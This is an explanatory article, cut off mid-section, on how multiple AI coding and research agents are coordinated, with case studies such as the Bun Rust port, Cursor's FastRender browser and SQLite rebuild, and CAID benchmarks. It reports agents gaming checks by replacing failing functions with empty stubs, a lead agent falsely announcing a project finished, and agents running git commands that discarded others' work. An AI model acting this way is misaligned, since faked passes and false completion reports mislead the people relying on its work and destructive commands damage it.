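# Task coordination, logging and concurrency in AI agents

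## What automation agents are and what they are asked to do

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model picks an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result and picks the next action, until the task ends. People use agents to repair software, investigate faults, search the web and prepare documents. In 2025 even sophisticated agents often worked alone in a single thread. By 2026 many people ran several at once on the same files, servers and accounts, which created three practical problems. Someone or something has to divide the work and pass results along (task coordination). Actions that overlap in time can interfere with each other (concurrency). And someone may later need to find out from the records which agent did what (logging). Engineers disagree about the best arrangement. Some put one agent in charge of the others, some let agents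 work as equals, and some rely on rules that the underlying software enforces regardless of what the agents decide.

### One task, step by step

Suppose a developer types, "The invoice test fails. Find out why and fix it." The harness, the ordinary software around the model, sends this request to the model with a list of available tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request to run the invoice test. The harness runs the test and returns the output, which shows a total of 107.99 where the test expected 108.00. The model then makes a tool call to read the file that computes totals. The code there rounds each line of the invoice before adding tax, so the model makes another call to move the rounding to the end. It then makes a call to rerun the test, which passes. The model writes a short closing message with no tool call,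 so the harness stops the loop.

The model keeps no memory between those steps. The harness stores the history and resends all of it each time, so every result makes the next request longer. Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word, and providers charge by the token. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once, and long tasks reach that limit. In the web-research feature that the AI company Anthropic built for its assistant Claude, the model can't see text beyond 200,000 tokens, so the agent saves its plan to a separate memory before it starts searching, according to the company's *How we built our multi-agent research system*.

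Many harnesses run commands in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps an agent's mistakes from affecting the rest of the computer or network. Most harnesses now connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic released in November 2024. The owner of a service, or anyone else, can write an MCP server, a small program that gives the harness a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it takes, and the harness places the list in the model's context window. When the model requests a tool, the harness forwards the request to the server, which does the work and returns the result. The model chooses tools mainly by their descriptions, and Anthropic's engineers found that a bad description could send an agent down a completely wrong path.

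Agents that write software mostly work in git, the standard system for tracking changes to code. A repository holds a project's files and their history, and a commit records one set of changes. A branch is a separate line of commits, which lets a developer or an agent change the code without touching the main version. A merge combines two branches. Git reports a conflict when both branches have changed the same lines, but it does not detect when a change in one file breaks code in another. A pull request is a request for a project's maintainers to review a branch and merge it. A worktree is an extra folder with its own copy of the files, and engineers often give an agent one so that it can work in isolation.

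The loop was in use before the products that made it useful. In spring 2023 Toran Bruce Richards published Auto-GPT and Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, two open-source programs that let OpenAI's model GPT-4 write its own list of subtasks and work through it. Both drew enormous attention but seldom finished anything substantial. The agents lost track of the task, repeated steps, and ran up bills because they failed to stop when they should have. GPT-4's standard context window held about 8,000 tokens at the time, compared with roughly 200,000 for Anthropic's research agent two years later. The models and harnesses have improved a great deal since then, but the loop is essentially the same.

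### What the usage studies count

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 measure what agents do, and each counts something different. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined single tool calls from the company's business customers and sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's later *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) sorted Claude Code sessions by kind of work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all OpenAI employees or paid contractors, analysed Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) questioned people who build agents. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, classified the tools on public MCP servers.

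| Study | Period | Sample | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, on autonomy | Late 2025 to early 2026 | 998,481 random tool calls; interactive Claude Code sessions | Other providers' models; how a customer's single calls join into a task |
| Anthropic, on expertise | October 2025 to April 2026 | About 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people | Non-interactive runs; whether anyone used the finished work |
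| Johnston and colleagues | Up to June 2026 | Codex and ChatGPT accounts, with samples of 0.1% to 4% of users for some measures | Non-interactive runs, in the figures for running time |
| Pan and colleagues | April to November 2025 | 20 interviewed teams; 306 survey answers, 86 of them about deployed or pilot systems | Teams whose employers refused; most builders outside the researchers' networks |
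| Stein | November 2024 to February 2026 | 177,436 tools on 19,388 servers; download counts for 3,854 servers | Private tools; whether anyone calls a tool after downloading it |

In both companies' studies, a model reads and labels the records so that researchers don't have to read customers' conversations. The categories are therefore assigned by a model, and the companies could only partly check them.

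Software is the largest category in every count of activity. It accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field exceeds a few percent. It also accounts for 67% of the tools Stein collected, and servers that mainly offer such tools made up 90% of downloads. But even a coding product is used for much besides coding. Of the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic sorted, 56% went to writing, fixing or testing code or to directing other agents and automated pipelines, 17% to operating software, 14% to planning or exploring, and 13% to data analysis or prose. Over the seven months, the share spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while analysis and prose roughly doubled to about 20%. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), Codex had more than 5 million weekly users in June 2026, and about a fifth were knowledge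 workers rather than developers.

The survey of builders gives a different ranking. Among the deployed systems whose field Pan and colleagues could establish, 48% served technology, 44% finance and banking and 42% corporate services (one system could count in several fields). Much of the difference probably arises because the survey counts systems, while the other data count calls. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls as it edits file after file where an insurance agent makes five, so a random sample of calls will include far more from the coding agent. The sample therefore supports the claim that half of agent activity is software, but not that half of agents are built for software.

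### How long they run

Most runs are short. Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. Turn length changed mainly at the extreme, where the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as new users arrived. A typical session has about four turns, and each instruction leads to around ten actions on average, occasionally more than a hundred. In 2025, agents in 68% of the deployed systems in Pan and colleagues' survey took at most ten steps before a person stepped in.

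Tasks have grown much faster than the median turn. Johnston and colleagues had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request, in a small sample of individual users who had agreed to share their data. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. These estimates do not measure whether Codex completed the requests.

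In June 2026, most Codex users outside OpenAI still did not run agents in parallel. Johnston and colleagues found that about two-thirds never had two turns overlapping in the week they examined. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users kept to one turn at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. The median employee's agents worked a total of 2.5 hours in a day, and the 99th percentile was about 71 hours, which is possible only with several agents running at once. OpenAI's staff pay nothing for usage and know the product well, so other workplaces may come to use agents this way, or OpenAI may just be unusual.

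All of these run lengths come from interactive use. Neither company's figures include unattended agents started by scripts, though Anthropic says such non-interactive use makes up a substantial share of activity. This is a serious gap for the study of coordination, because agents in unattended runs must resolve conflicts without a person's help.

### Reading, changing and undoing

Stein divides tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. The last group's share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, largely because developers took up general tools that control a web browser or a whole computer. Stein had to count every installation of a server as one use of each tool on it, so these figures measure what people install, not how often agents use each tool.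 An agent with ten tools for changing things may mostly read data.

Some actions change something but are easy to reverse, such as an edit to a file. Anthropic judged 0.8% of the sampled tool calls irreversible, the typical case being an email to a customer. The labelling model was given only the context around each call and could not always tell a real action from a simulated one, so some of the financial trades in the sample may never have happened. If irreversible actions were spread evenly, a run of 100 actions would have about a 55% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). They are surely not spread evenly, since an agent that answers customers' emails will take many, while one that edits code in a sandbox will take none. A team therefore needs to count irreversible actions for its own agents, because the average will be too high or too low for them.

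### Three assignments

The team that runs the servers for Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, has its own agent look at every alarm first, according to *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026). A small program watches the ticket queue and starts one agent session per ticket. One Sunday at 2:33 a.m., an alarm went off because a model's answers were stalling halfway. Thirteen and a half minutes later, the ticket had a diagnosis, with other explanations ruled out, and a recommended next step, so the engineer on call only had to decide what to do. Each claim on the ticket links to the query behind it.

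In this work 96.9% of the agent's tool calls are reads, partly because the agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts and partly because diagnosis mostly involves reading. Stein's 65% counts installed tools rather than calls, so the two figures don't conflict. The context window is a harder constraint than permissions. The team has 107 written playbooks for different kinds of incident, and the agent sees only an index of them until one matches. Somarouthu reports that loading the playbooks into the instructions stops working at about the tenth, and that running out of context ends more long investigations than anything else does.

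The second assignment was far larger. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from 535,496 lines of the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun, employs Sumner and made the model the agents used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The account therefore comes from an interested party, though it is unusually detailed about what went wrong.

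Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude deciding how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and had agents work out how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Both sets of decisions went into files for the other agents to read. The agents then translated three source files as a trial, followed by the full set of 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others checked it for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. About two minutes in, the agents began to interfere with each other's work. They shared one folder, and one agent ran a git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes there, including other agents' work. Agents then ran a command that restores such changes and another that discards them. Giving each agent a separate copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands and later split the work across four worktrees with 16 agents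 in each.

At their peak, these 64 agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, none of which worked yet. Compiling the code turned up about 16,000 errors, and getting the tests to pass took most of the remaining days. Bun puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices. Over the 11 days, the agents wrote 690 million tokens, while the model took in 72 billion tokens it had already processed, about a hundred times as many, because the history was resent at every step. All the existing tests passed before the merge, and users have since found 19 regressions, which are now fixed.

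In the third assignment, from 2025, Anthropic asked its research system to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. A lead agent divided the question among workers, each with its own context window, which searched at the same time and reported back. Anthropic reports that this system found the correct answers, while a single agent searching company after company did not.

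### Parts that separate and parts that do not

The board-member question is easy to split up because its parts are independent. In 1966, the computer scientist Arthur Bernstein gave an exact condition for independence between programs running in parallel. Let *R(a)* be the set of things subtask *a* reads and *W(a)* the set of things it changes, and define *R(b)* and *W(b)* the same way for subtask *b*. The two are independent if nothing in *W(a)* is also in *R(b)* or *W(b)*, and nothing in *W(b)* is in *R(a)*. Then it makes no difference which runs first or whether they run together. If the condition fails, one subtask either needs the other's result or can disturb it, and the order matters. The condition is harder to apply to agents because they decide what to read and change as they work, and nobody can list the sets beforehand with much confidence.

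The research workers easily pass the test because they only read public web pages, change nothing but their own notes, and can't learn about one company's board by researching another's. Only the final answer depends on all of their findings.

An alarm investigation is mostly sequential. Somarouthu writes that "each result determines the next query", so a second agent cannot start on the next query early. Some side checks can run in parallel, and so, normally, can separate tickets. But ten alarms may have one cause, and then ten agents may try to file the same complaint with the same upstream team. Kiro's software handles this with a shared record that lets only one of the filings through.

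In the Bun port, agents could translate files almost independently because Sumner had settled the common decisions first. Compiling the files took more coordination, since code in one package calls functions in another and a repair in one place can cause an error elsewhere. Sumner had the compiler run only at the start of each round to keep agents from interfering with each other, so the error list went out of date as they worked (a stale read, in database terms). One later regression came from a missed dependency. During translation, an agent set a size limit to a placeholder value of 64, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real one. No later phase did, so Bun's ceiling on stored filenames fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the new limit.

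Anthropic's engineers wrote in 2025 that most coding tasks have fewer parts that can truly be done in parallel than research does. The Bun port doesn't contradict this, because the old program served as a complete specification for the translation, and the port also had a test suite with over a million checks that did not depend on the programming language. Few software projects begin with either, and when the design is still open, each agent usually has to read the design decisions made by the agent before it.

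### Tasks that cannot succeed as written

Some assignments can't be completed as given. Early versions of Anthropic's research system searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. An agent will also fail if it searches the web for something recorded only in a company's internal chat. In such cases the agent can keep searching indefinitely, because a failed search never proves that the next one will fail. Anthropic responded in part by writing effort limits into the instructions, such as one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact.

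A person could often supply what the agent is missing. According to Anthropic, 12% of the stops Claude Code makes on its own are to ask for a password or other access, and 13% are to clarify a vague request. An unattended agent has nobody to ask, so its harness needs some other way to end the run.

A third outcome is that agents follow the literal instruction without doing the intended work. This is harder to notice, and it can happen even when the task is possible. When agents were told to get all of Bun's packages to compile, they began replacing functions that had errors with empty ones and writing long comments to justify the workarounds. The compiler could not catch this, because an empty function compiles as well as a working one. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the practice stopped within hours.

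## The case for one agent in charge, alone or with workers

The agents that ported Bun had little to disagree about, because Sumner had settled the shared decisions before they started. Similarly, many engineers think a single agent should always make the decisions that affect every part of a job. They disagree about what other agents may do. Some want no other agents, or only ones that look things up and give advice. Others let a lead agent assign parts of the job, including changes to files, to workers that report only to it.

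### The Flappy Bird argument

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, published *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) on 12 June 2025. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* bluntly advises developers against having one agent split a task among parallel workers and combine their results. Yan's example is a request for a copy of Flappy Bird, a mobile game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between pipes. The lead agent asks one worker for the moving background and another for the bird. The first worker misreads its instruction and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. The lead agent then has to combine two parts that don't fit together.

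Yan thinks it isn't enough to also give each worker the user's original request, because by the time an agent splits a task, it has usually exchanged several messages with the user and made some tool calls, and any detail in them may change what a subtask means. Yan's first principle is therefore to share context in full, by giving each worker the whole transcript of the earlier agent's run and not just a summary.

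Even if both workers start with the full transcript, the game's bird and background may still come out in different visual styles. Workers running at the same time can't see each other's work, and since nobody specified a style, each chooses one as it draws. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and that conflicting decisions give bad results. Sharing more at the start can't prevent this, because the workers make these decisions later.

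The simplest design that satisfies both principles is a single agent that does everything in sequence. For tasks long enough to overflow the agent's context window, Yan proposed adding a second model, used only to compress the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition had trained a small model for this. Yan warned that the compression is hard to get right and that the agent still reaches a limit eventually.

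Yan gave no measurements, and the game is a thought experiment. The essay's best evidence is a practice that developers had largely dropped. In 2024, many coding tools had a large model describe an edit in words and a small model make it, but the small model often misread slight ambiguities. By 2025, a single model more often did both in one step. Yan also pointed to Claude Code, which at the time started extra agents mainly to answer questions and never worked alongside them. That restriction no longer applies. According to Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, workers can now run in parallel, each with its own context window, and return only their results.

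Yan did not expect the problem to last. When human engineers make conflicting changes, they talk until they agree. Agents in 2025 could not do this reliably, but Yan guessed that they would learn to as they got better at communicating with people.

### One writer with advisers

Ten months later, Yan (2026) narrowed the advice in *Multi-Agents*. Swarms of agents that all write in parallel still had little real adoption, but Cognition had found working designs in which several agents contribute intelligence to a task and one of them makes all the changes.

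In one of these, Devin writes a change and a separate agent reviews the pull request before a person sees it. The reviewer catches an average of two bugs per pull request, and about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes. That averages slightly more than one severe bug per change that Devin had treated as finished. Yan doesn't report the false alarm rate or how many of the bugs Devin would have found if told to recheck its own work.

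The reviewer works best when it has seen none of the coding agent's history, which is in tension with the 2025 principle of sharing everything. Yan's explanation is that models make worse decisions as their context grows, and an agent that has spent hours reading files and fixing errors has accumulated a lot of text the reviewer doesn't need. A reviewer that doesn't know the user's instructions may also question the result of a bad one, such as a request for an insecure design. Devin knows the instructions, so it decides which findings to act on. Without that filter, the two agents can get stuck in a loop or do work nobody asked for. Yan's principle about conflicting decisions still holds, but how much context an agent should get now depends on its role.

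Cognition also gave a fast, cheap model a tool for consulting a more expensive one, which Yan calls a "smart friend". The cheap model has to detect when a problem is too hard for it. Cognition's SWE-1.5 was not good enough at this, though its successor, SWE-1.6, came closer. The arrangement worked well between leading models from different companies, where the choice between them depends mostly on which is better at debugging or writing tests. Cognition got the best results when the model using the tool sent its full context with a broad question such as "what should I do?"

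The last design fits the rule of one writer less easily. A managing Devin splits up a large job, such as a feature that needs ten pull requests, starts child Devins on the pieces and combines the results. Managers tended to give over-detailed instructions about code they didn't know well. They also assumed that the children could see what the managers saw, and children did not by default pass on discoveries that their siblings needed. Cognition had to address each fault separately and was still doing so in April 2026. Yan nevertheless concluded that systems work best when "writes stay single-threaded". With several children writing, this can only mean that each piece has one writer, a much weaker rule than the 2025 position. Cognition has continued in this direction. Shao (2026), in *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent*, reported in November on a product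 that can oversee software projects for days or weeks.

### Anthropic's research system

The day after Yan's first essay appeared, Anthropic published its account of the research system that found the S&P 500 board members. The system uses the arrangement Yan had warned against, a lead agent with parallel workers.

The lead agent thinks through the user's question and writes a plan. It decides how many workers the question needs and writes instructions for each one, with an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of the subtask. It usually starts three to five workers at once. Each worker runs several searches in parallel, judges the results, adjusts its next query and returns its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether they are enough. If they aren't, it changes the plan or starts more workers. At the end, a separate agent matches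 the report's claims to sources.

The results depend heavily on the instructions the lead agent gives its workers. Early versions of the lead agent wrote short ones, such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker then looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. This is the same kind of misunderstanding as in the Flappy Bird example, but it does less damage because the workers don't build anything that has to fit together, and the report is written only after they finish. Duplicate searches waste money, and a search on the wrong year leaves a gap that the lead agent can notice and fill. Yan makes the same point in a 2026 essay, writing that both companies first found several agents useful when the workers were read-only.

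With Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as workers, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores. Running workers and searches in parallel also cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

The system uses about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while a single agent uses about four times as many, so the gain came with a nearly fourfold increase in token use. Anthropic also analysed BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, and found that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from using more tokens, and dividing the work may help mainly by letting the system use more than one context window allows. Anthropic likewise writes that such systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens.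 It recommends them for valuable tasks with many independent parts, but not for work in which all agents need the same context.

### From equal agents to planners

Cursor, which makes a widely used code editor, started from the opposite assumption. It wanted to know whether hundreds of agents could build one large program, and its engineer Wilson Lin thought a central plan would be too rigid for a project whose path nobody could foresee. Lin described the results in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026.

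At first, the agents were equals and shared a file that showed who was doing what. Each agent would read the file, claim a task and update its status. A lock, which only one agent could hold at a time, was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task. But agents held the lock for too long or did not release it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without acquiring it at all. Even when the lock worked, agents spent most of their time waiting for it, and 20 agents did about as much work as two or three.

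Lin then removed the lock and let agents read the file freely. The software rejected a write if the file had changed since the agent last read it, a method that database engineers call optimistic concurrency control. This was simpler and more robust, but the project still made no real progress. Agents avoided the difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none of them took responsibility for getting a whole feature to work.

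These trials count more against the particular design than against equality itself, because a harness can release a lock automatically when an agent crashes, and Lin's equal agents had little besides a status file to coordinate with. But other evidence also counts against equality. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with a defined request and response, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) found that groups of users in four simulated settings did better with one shared agent than with an agent each.

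Cursor's next design gave the agents different roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, workers each carried out one task without thinking about the rest, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to start another. In January Lin wrote that this had solved most of the coordination problems. Lin's longer account the next month, *Towards self-driving codebases*, shows how many attempts it took.

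In the version with a judge, a planner wrote the full plan, and a single lead agent was responsible for completing it. The system had to wait for the slowest worker, and a plan fixed at the start couldn't account for problems that came up later. Lin merged the planner into the lead agent, let it run continuously and removed the judge. The lead agent then began to sleep at random, stop launching workers, do the work itself and announce that the project was finished when it wasn't. Lin thought the agent was overloaded because it had to plan, explore, hand out tasks, check on workers, review code, edit it, merge it and judge whether the job was done.

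In the final design, a root planner owns the user's whole request and writes no code. When part of the request is big enough, the root planner starts another planner to own that part, and that planner may start others. A worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the repository and talks to no other agent. When it finishes, it writes a handoff covering what it did and any concerns, findings and departures from the instructions. The harness delivers the handoff to the planner that asked for the work, even if that planner had considered itself done.

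No agent in this design is in charge in Yan's original sense. The root planner has no information about which worker takes up its tasks, or whether any does. But every part of the job has exactly one owner, which was not the case when the agents were equals.

### What the browser was worth

Cursor tested the system by having it build a web browser, FastRender, in about a week. In the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that about 2,000 agents ran at once at the peak, with some 300 on each machine. The agents wrote over a million lines of Rust. Lin said that most commits caused no merge conflict, because the planners had divided the work well.

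Two days after Cursor's announcement, a pseudonymous blogger tried to build the browser. In *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, embedding-shapes (2026) reported that the build failed with 34 errors, that none of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly, and that recent pull requests had been merged while their automatic checks were failing. Cursor's post gave the impression that the browser worked, though Cursor had never written that it did.

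Lin answered that Cursor tolerated errors on purpose. When every commit had to be perfect, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents would try to fix it and get in each other's way. When some errors were allowed, they appeared and disappeared at a low, steady rate, and Lin suggested that an agent should regularly take a snapshot and clean it up for release. The answer is reasonable but incomplete. At Cursor's reported peak of about 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits take six minutes, so the blogger's check may have covered very little of the project's history. But Cursor had announced the result without making a clean snapshot, and outsiders could not tell a steady error rate from a broken program.

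The browser did run. The software developer Simon Willison built it after Cursor added instructions. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note that shares its title with Lin's post, Willison (2026) reports that Google's home page and his own blog were legible but had obvious faults. JavaScript did not work because one agent had switched it off while others were still writing the engine for it. Another agent had imported an existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting. Agents also used an outside library for page layout, although the browser was supposed to be built from scratch. Lin had never told them which libraries to avoid, so they decided implicitly, much as Yan would have predicted. A later run had an explicit list of libraries to avoid.

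The code is also hard to change. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated it 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. It scored 2.1 out of 5 for architecture because its components depend on each other too closely. The firm sells this kind of analysis and did not test how well the browser works. If the rating is right, it counts against the method in particular, because agents can't safely change such closely coupled components in parallel.

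The blogger then built a rival browser by directing a single agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, this produced a basic browser in three days, in 20,000 lines of Rust with no outside Rust libraries. The comparison is uneven because a skilled engineer steered that agent throughout, while nobody could steer Cursor's agents. For a basic browser, though, Cursor's thousands of agents had no visible advantage over one well-directed agent, and they wrote at least fifty times as much code.

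### The SQLite rebuild

Cursor's next test dealt with some of this criticism. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, July 2026) describes a test in which agents had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor gave its old and new systems the same models and the same amount of time, then graded the results on a suite of millions of database queries that the agents didn't know about. After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the suite, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. The new system later reached 100% with every combination of models.

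The old system did worst with the model Grok 4.5. Its agents made 68,000 commits in two hours and ran into more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused the run. A single file, which 1,173 agents had touched, accounted for 7,771 of those conflicts. The new system had fewer than 1,000 conflicts in four hours, mostly because it made fewer commits. The old run made commits at about 70 times the pace of the new one, so the new run made roughly 2,000 in four hours if its pace held. On that estimate, conflicts per commit fell from about one to less than a half, a much smaller improvement than the drop in total conflicts.

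Lin traces the worst failures to planners that did not know about each other and built the same thing twice. The old Grok run produced 54 packages, including three separate ones for SQL, the database's query language. The new run ended with nine. Planners in the new system must make design decisions themselves instead of passing them down, and ensure that no two branches of the project decide the same question. They record the decisions in shared design documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a reference to the document, which the compiler checks. If two documents contradict each other, another agent merges them and the change reaches the code through the references. Planners can't foresee every choice, but this procedure applies Yan's second principle to the questions they know about by assigning each one to a single agent and recording the answer.

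The new system also produced far less code. With Anthropic's Fable 5 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, both systems eventually passed the whole suite, the old one with 64,305 lines and the new one with 9,908. Cursor changed many things between the two systems, including the version control software, the instructions and the reviews, and it appears to have run each combination once. The results support the new system as a whole but don't show how much the rules about decisions contributed.

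Costs ranged from $1,339, with Opus 4.8 planning and Composer 2.5 doing the work, to $10,565 with GPT-5.5 in both roles. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* adds two figures from Cursor's chart, $5,153 for a run using only Opus 4.8 and $20,057 for one using only Fable 5, though Cursor graded those two informally. The savings come mainly from the low price of the workers' tokens. Lin argues that only a few moments in a large task need the best model, such as the first division of the work and the main design choices, and that cheap models can follow a plan that leaves nothing open. The run with Fable 5 as planner cost $2,234, more than the one with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 wrote far fewer planning tokens, but its workers used several times as many tokens as Opus 4.8's, perhaps because its plans left them more to work out.

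Cursor has also used one planner with many workers on independent problems, where no worker's output has to fit with another's. Lin, Modi and colleagues, in *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, had such a system optimise 235 small programs that run on NVIDIA's AI chips. Its versions were on average 38% faster than a single agent's, and were faster for 149 of the 235 programs. The planner could move workers to the programs whose measured speeds showed the most room for improvement. Lin and colleagues do not report how much computing the single agent had, so part of the gain may again come from using more computing.

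### Isolated copies

Workers that change the same program need protection from each other's unfinished edits. The usual method is to give each worker an isolated copy of the files and merge its changes when it is done. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes a coding assistant that follows a typical version of this procedure. The assistant creates a new git branch and worktree for each task and makes all its changes there. If the user has uncommitted changes, the assistant copies them in too and marks them as a baseline, so that the merge transfers only its own changes. A lock on the repository allows only one merge at a time.

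In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng and Neubig (2026) measured the effect of isolating workers from each other. In their system, CAID (Centralized Asynchronous Isolated Delegation), a lead agent studies the repository and draws a graph showing which parts depend on which. It assigns a part only when everything that part depends on is finished and merged, and it gives files with circular dependencies to the same worker. Each worker writes its part in its own git worktree, runs the relevant tests and commits. The lead agent then tries to merge the commit. If there is a conflict, the worker that made the commit fetches the latest version, resolves the conflict and submits again. After each merge, the lead agent updates its record of finished parts and assigns the next ones.

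Geng and Neubig compared this with a single agent, and with a version in which all workers shared one folder and the lead agent told them to keep to separate files. They used two sets of tasks, PaperBench and Commit0-Lite. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce the main contributions of a research paper, and a model grades it. In Commit0-Lite, agents write Python libraries that must pass a set of tests. The scores below are for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

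| Tasks | One agent | Lead agent and workers, shared folder | Lead agent and workers, isolated copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperBench | 57.2% | 55.5% | 63.3% |
| Commit0-Lite | 53.1% | 56.1% | 59.1% |

On Commit0-Lite, telling workers to stay apart produced half of the gain. The files and their dependencies are already visible there, so the lead agent can divide them sensibly. On PaperBench, the lead agent has to infer a structure from the paper, and workers in a shared folder scored 1.7 points lower than one agent alone. That difference may be chance, but the 7.8-point gap between the shared folder and isolated copies is less likely to be.

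Isolated workers were slower and more expensive than a single agent. On PaperBench, CAID cost about twice as much and took 15% longer. On Commit0-Lite, it cost about four times as much and took more than twice as long. The workers ran in parallel, but they had to test and merge their changes one after another. Geng and Neubig report gains of 25.6 and 14.7 points in their summary, but those are for a weaker model, MiniMax 2.5. Sonnet 4.5 gained about six points on each benchmark, and stronger models may gain even less. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Zhang, 2026) found that parallel workers added about 1 to 5 points for up to 3.8 times the cost, and that this benefit shrinks as single agents get better at checking their own work.

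### Lost details, overloaded leads and clean merges

Critics of these designs object that a lead agent knows only what its workers tell it. A worker may read fifty files and return half a page, and the lead never sees what the worker left out as unimportant. Yan's compressed histories lose detail in the same way, even with a single agent. Cursor addresses this by having workers include doubts and departures from the plan in their handoffs, along with results. Lin also thinks the loss of detail is useful, because a planner that never sees low-level detail can keep the whole goal in view. Lin suspects that this explains more of the system's success than parallel work does. Cognition's experience with reviewers that start without prior context supports the idea that having less context can help.

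This reply is convincing when an agent can look up what it is missing, as a reviewer can by reading the code, but weaker when the agent doesn't know that anything is missing. In the Bun port, any agent could have read the comment about the placeholder size limit, but none acted on it.

The lead agent can also become a bottleneck. Anthropic's research system in 2025 waited for each batch of workers to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything, and the lead agent couldn't redirect workers in the meantime. In CAID, four workers did better than two on Commit0-Lite, but eight did worse than four. Poor delegation can also make a team do worse than a single agent. On one library, a single agent passed 17.4% of the tests. A run in which the lead agent assigned a file that most of the others depended on passed 34.3%, while a run in which it never assigned that file passed 8.7%.

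Cursor dealt with the bottleneck by adding planners and removing central checks. It had once passed all finished work through an agent called an integrator, but dropped it because hundreds of workers were queuing for it. In the new system, a neutral agent steps in only when changes conflict, because workers left to settle a conflict themselves tended to overwrite the other change or give up their own. But adding planners brings back the original problem at a higher level, as the three SQL packages showed. Central checking can also improve results, though it slows the work. When Geng and Neubig had the lead agent review every round of work on eight libraries, the pass rate was 60.2%, against 55.1% when workers checked their own work, and the runs took about 64% longer.

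The hardest objection to answer is that git can merge changes that don't work together. Suppose one worker changes the function that computes an invoice total so that it returns cents instead of dollars. Another worker, in its own copy, writes a new page that calls the function and treats the result as dollars. They have edited different files, so git merges both changes without a conflict, and the page shows totals a hundred times too large. Isolation contributes to the error because each worker tested its change in a copy that lacked the other's change.

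The standard reply is to test the merged version as well as the separate copies. A strict compiler also helps, and Lin valued Rust partly because compiling alone catches so many mistakes. But it would miss a mix-up between cents and dollars if both were plain numbers. Cursor's references to design documents would catch that mistake if a planner had recorded the unit as a decision. All these checks work only if somebody thought of the question beforehand, and in Yan's example nobody had. The bird and the background would probably be in separate files, git would merge them cleanly, and the tests would pass unless one of them covered how the game looks.

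## The case for agents working as equals

The main attraction of letting agents work as equals is that they can talk while they work. The workers in Yan's Flappy Bird example might have agreed on a visual style if they had been able to talk. Equal agents divide the job among themselves and tell each other what they are doing. An agent can raise a question with the others when it comes up, so no planner has to think of it beforehand. There is also no lead agent to become a bottleneck. In Cursor's early trials, equal agents coordinated badly and each left the hard tasks to the others, but supporters of the approach expect training to change that.

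Agents can be trained to work together without being equals, though. A company can train a lead agent to manage workers, and most published training so far has been for teams with a leader.

### The argument for training

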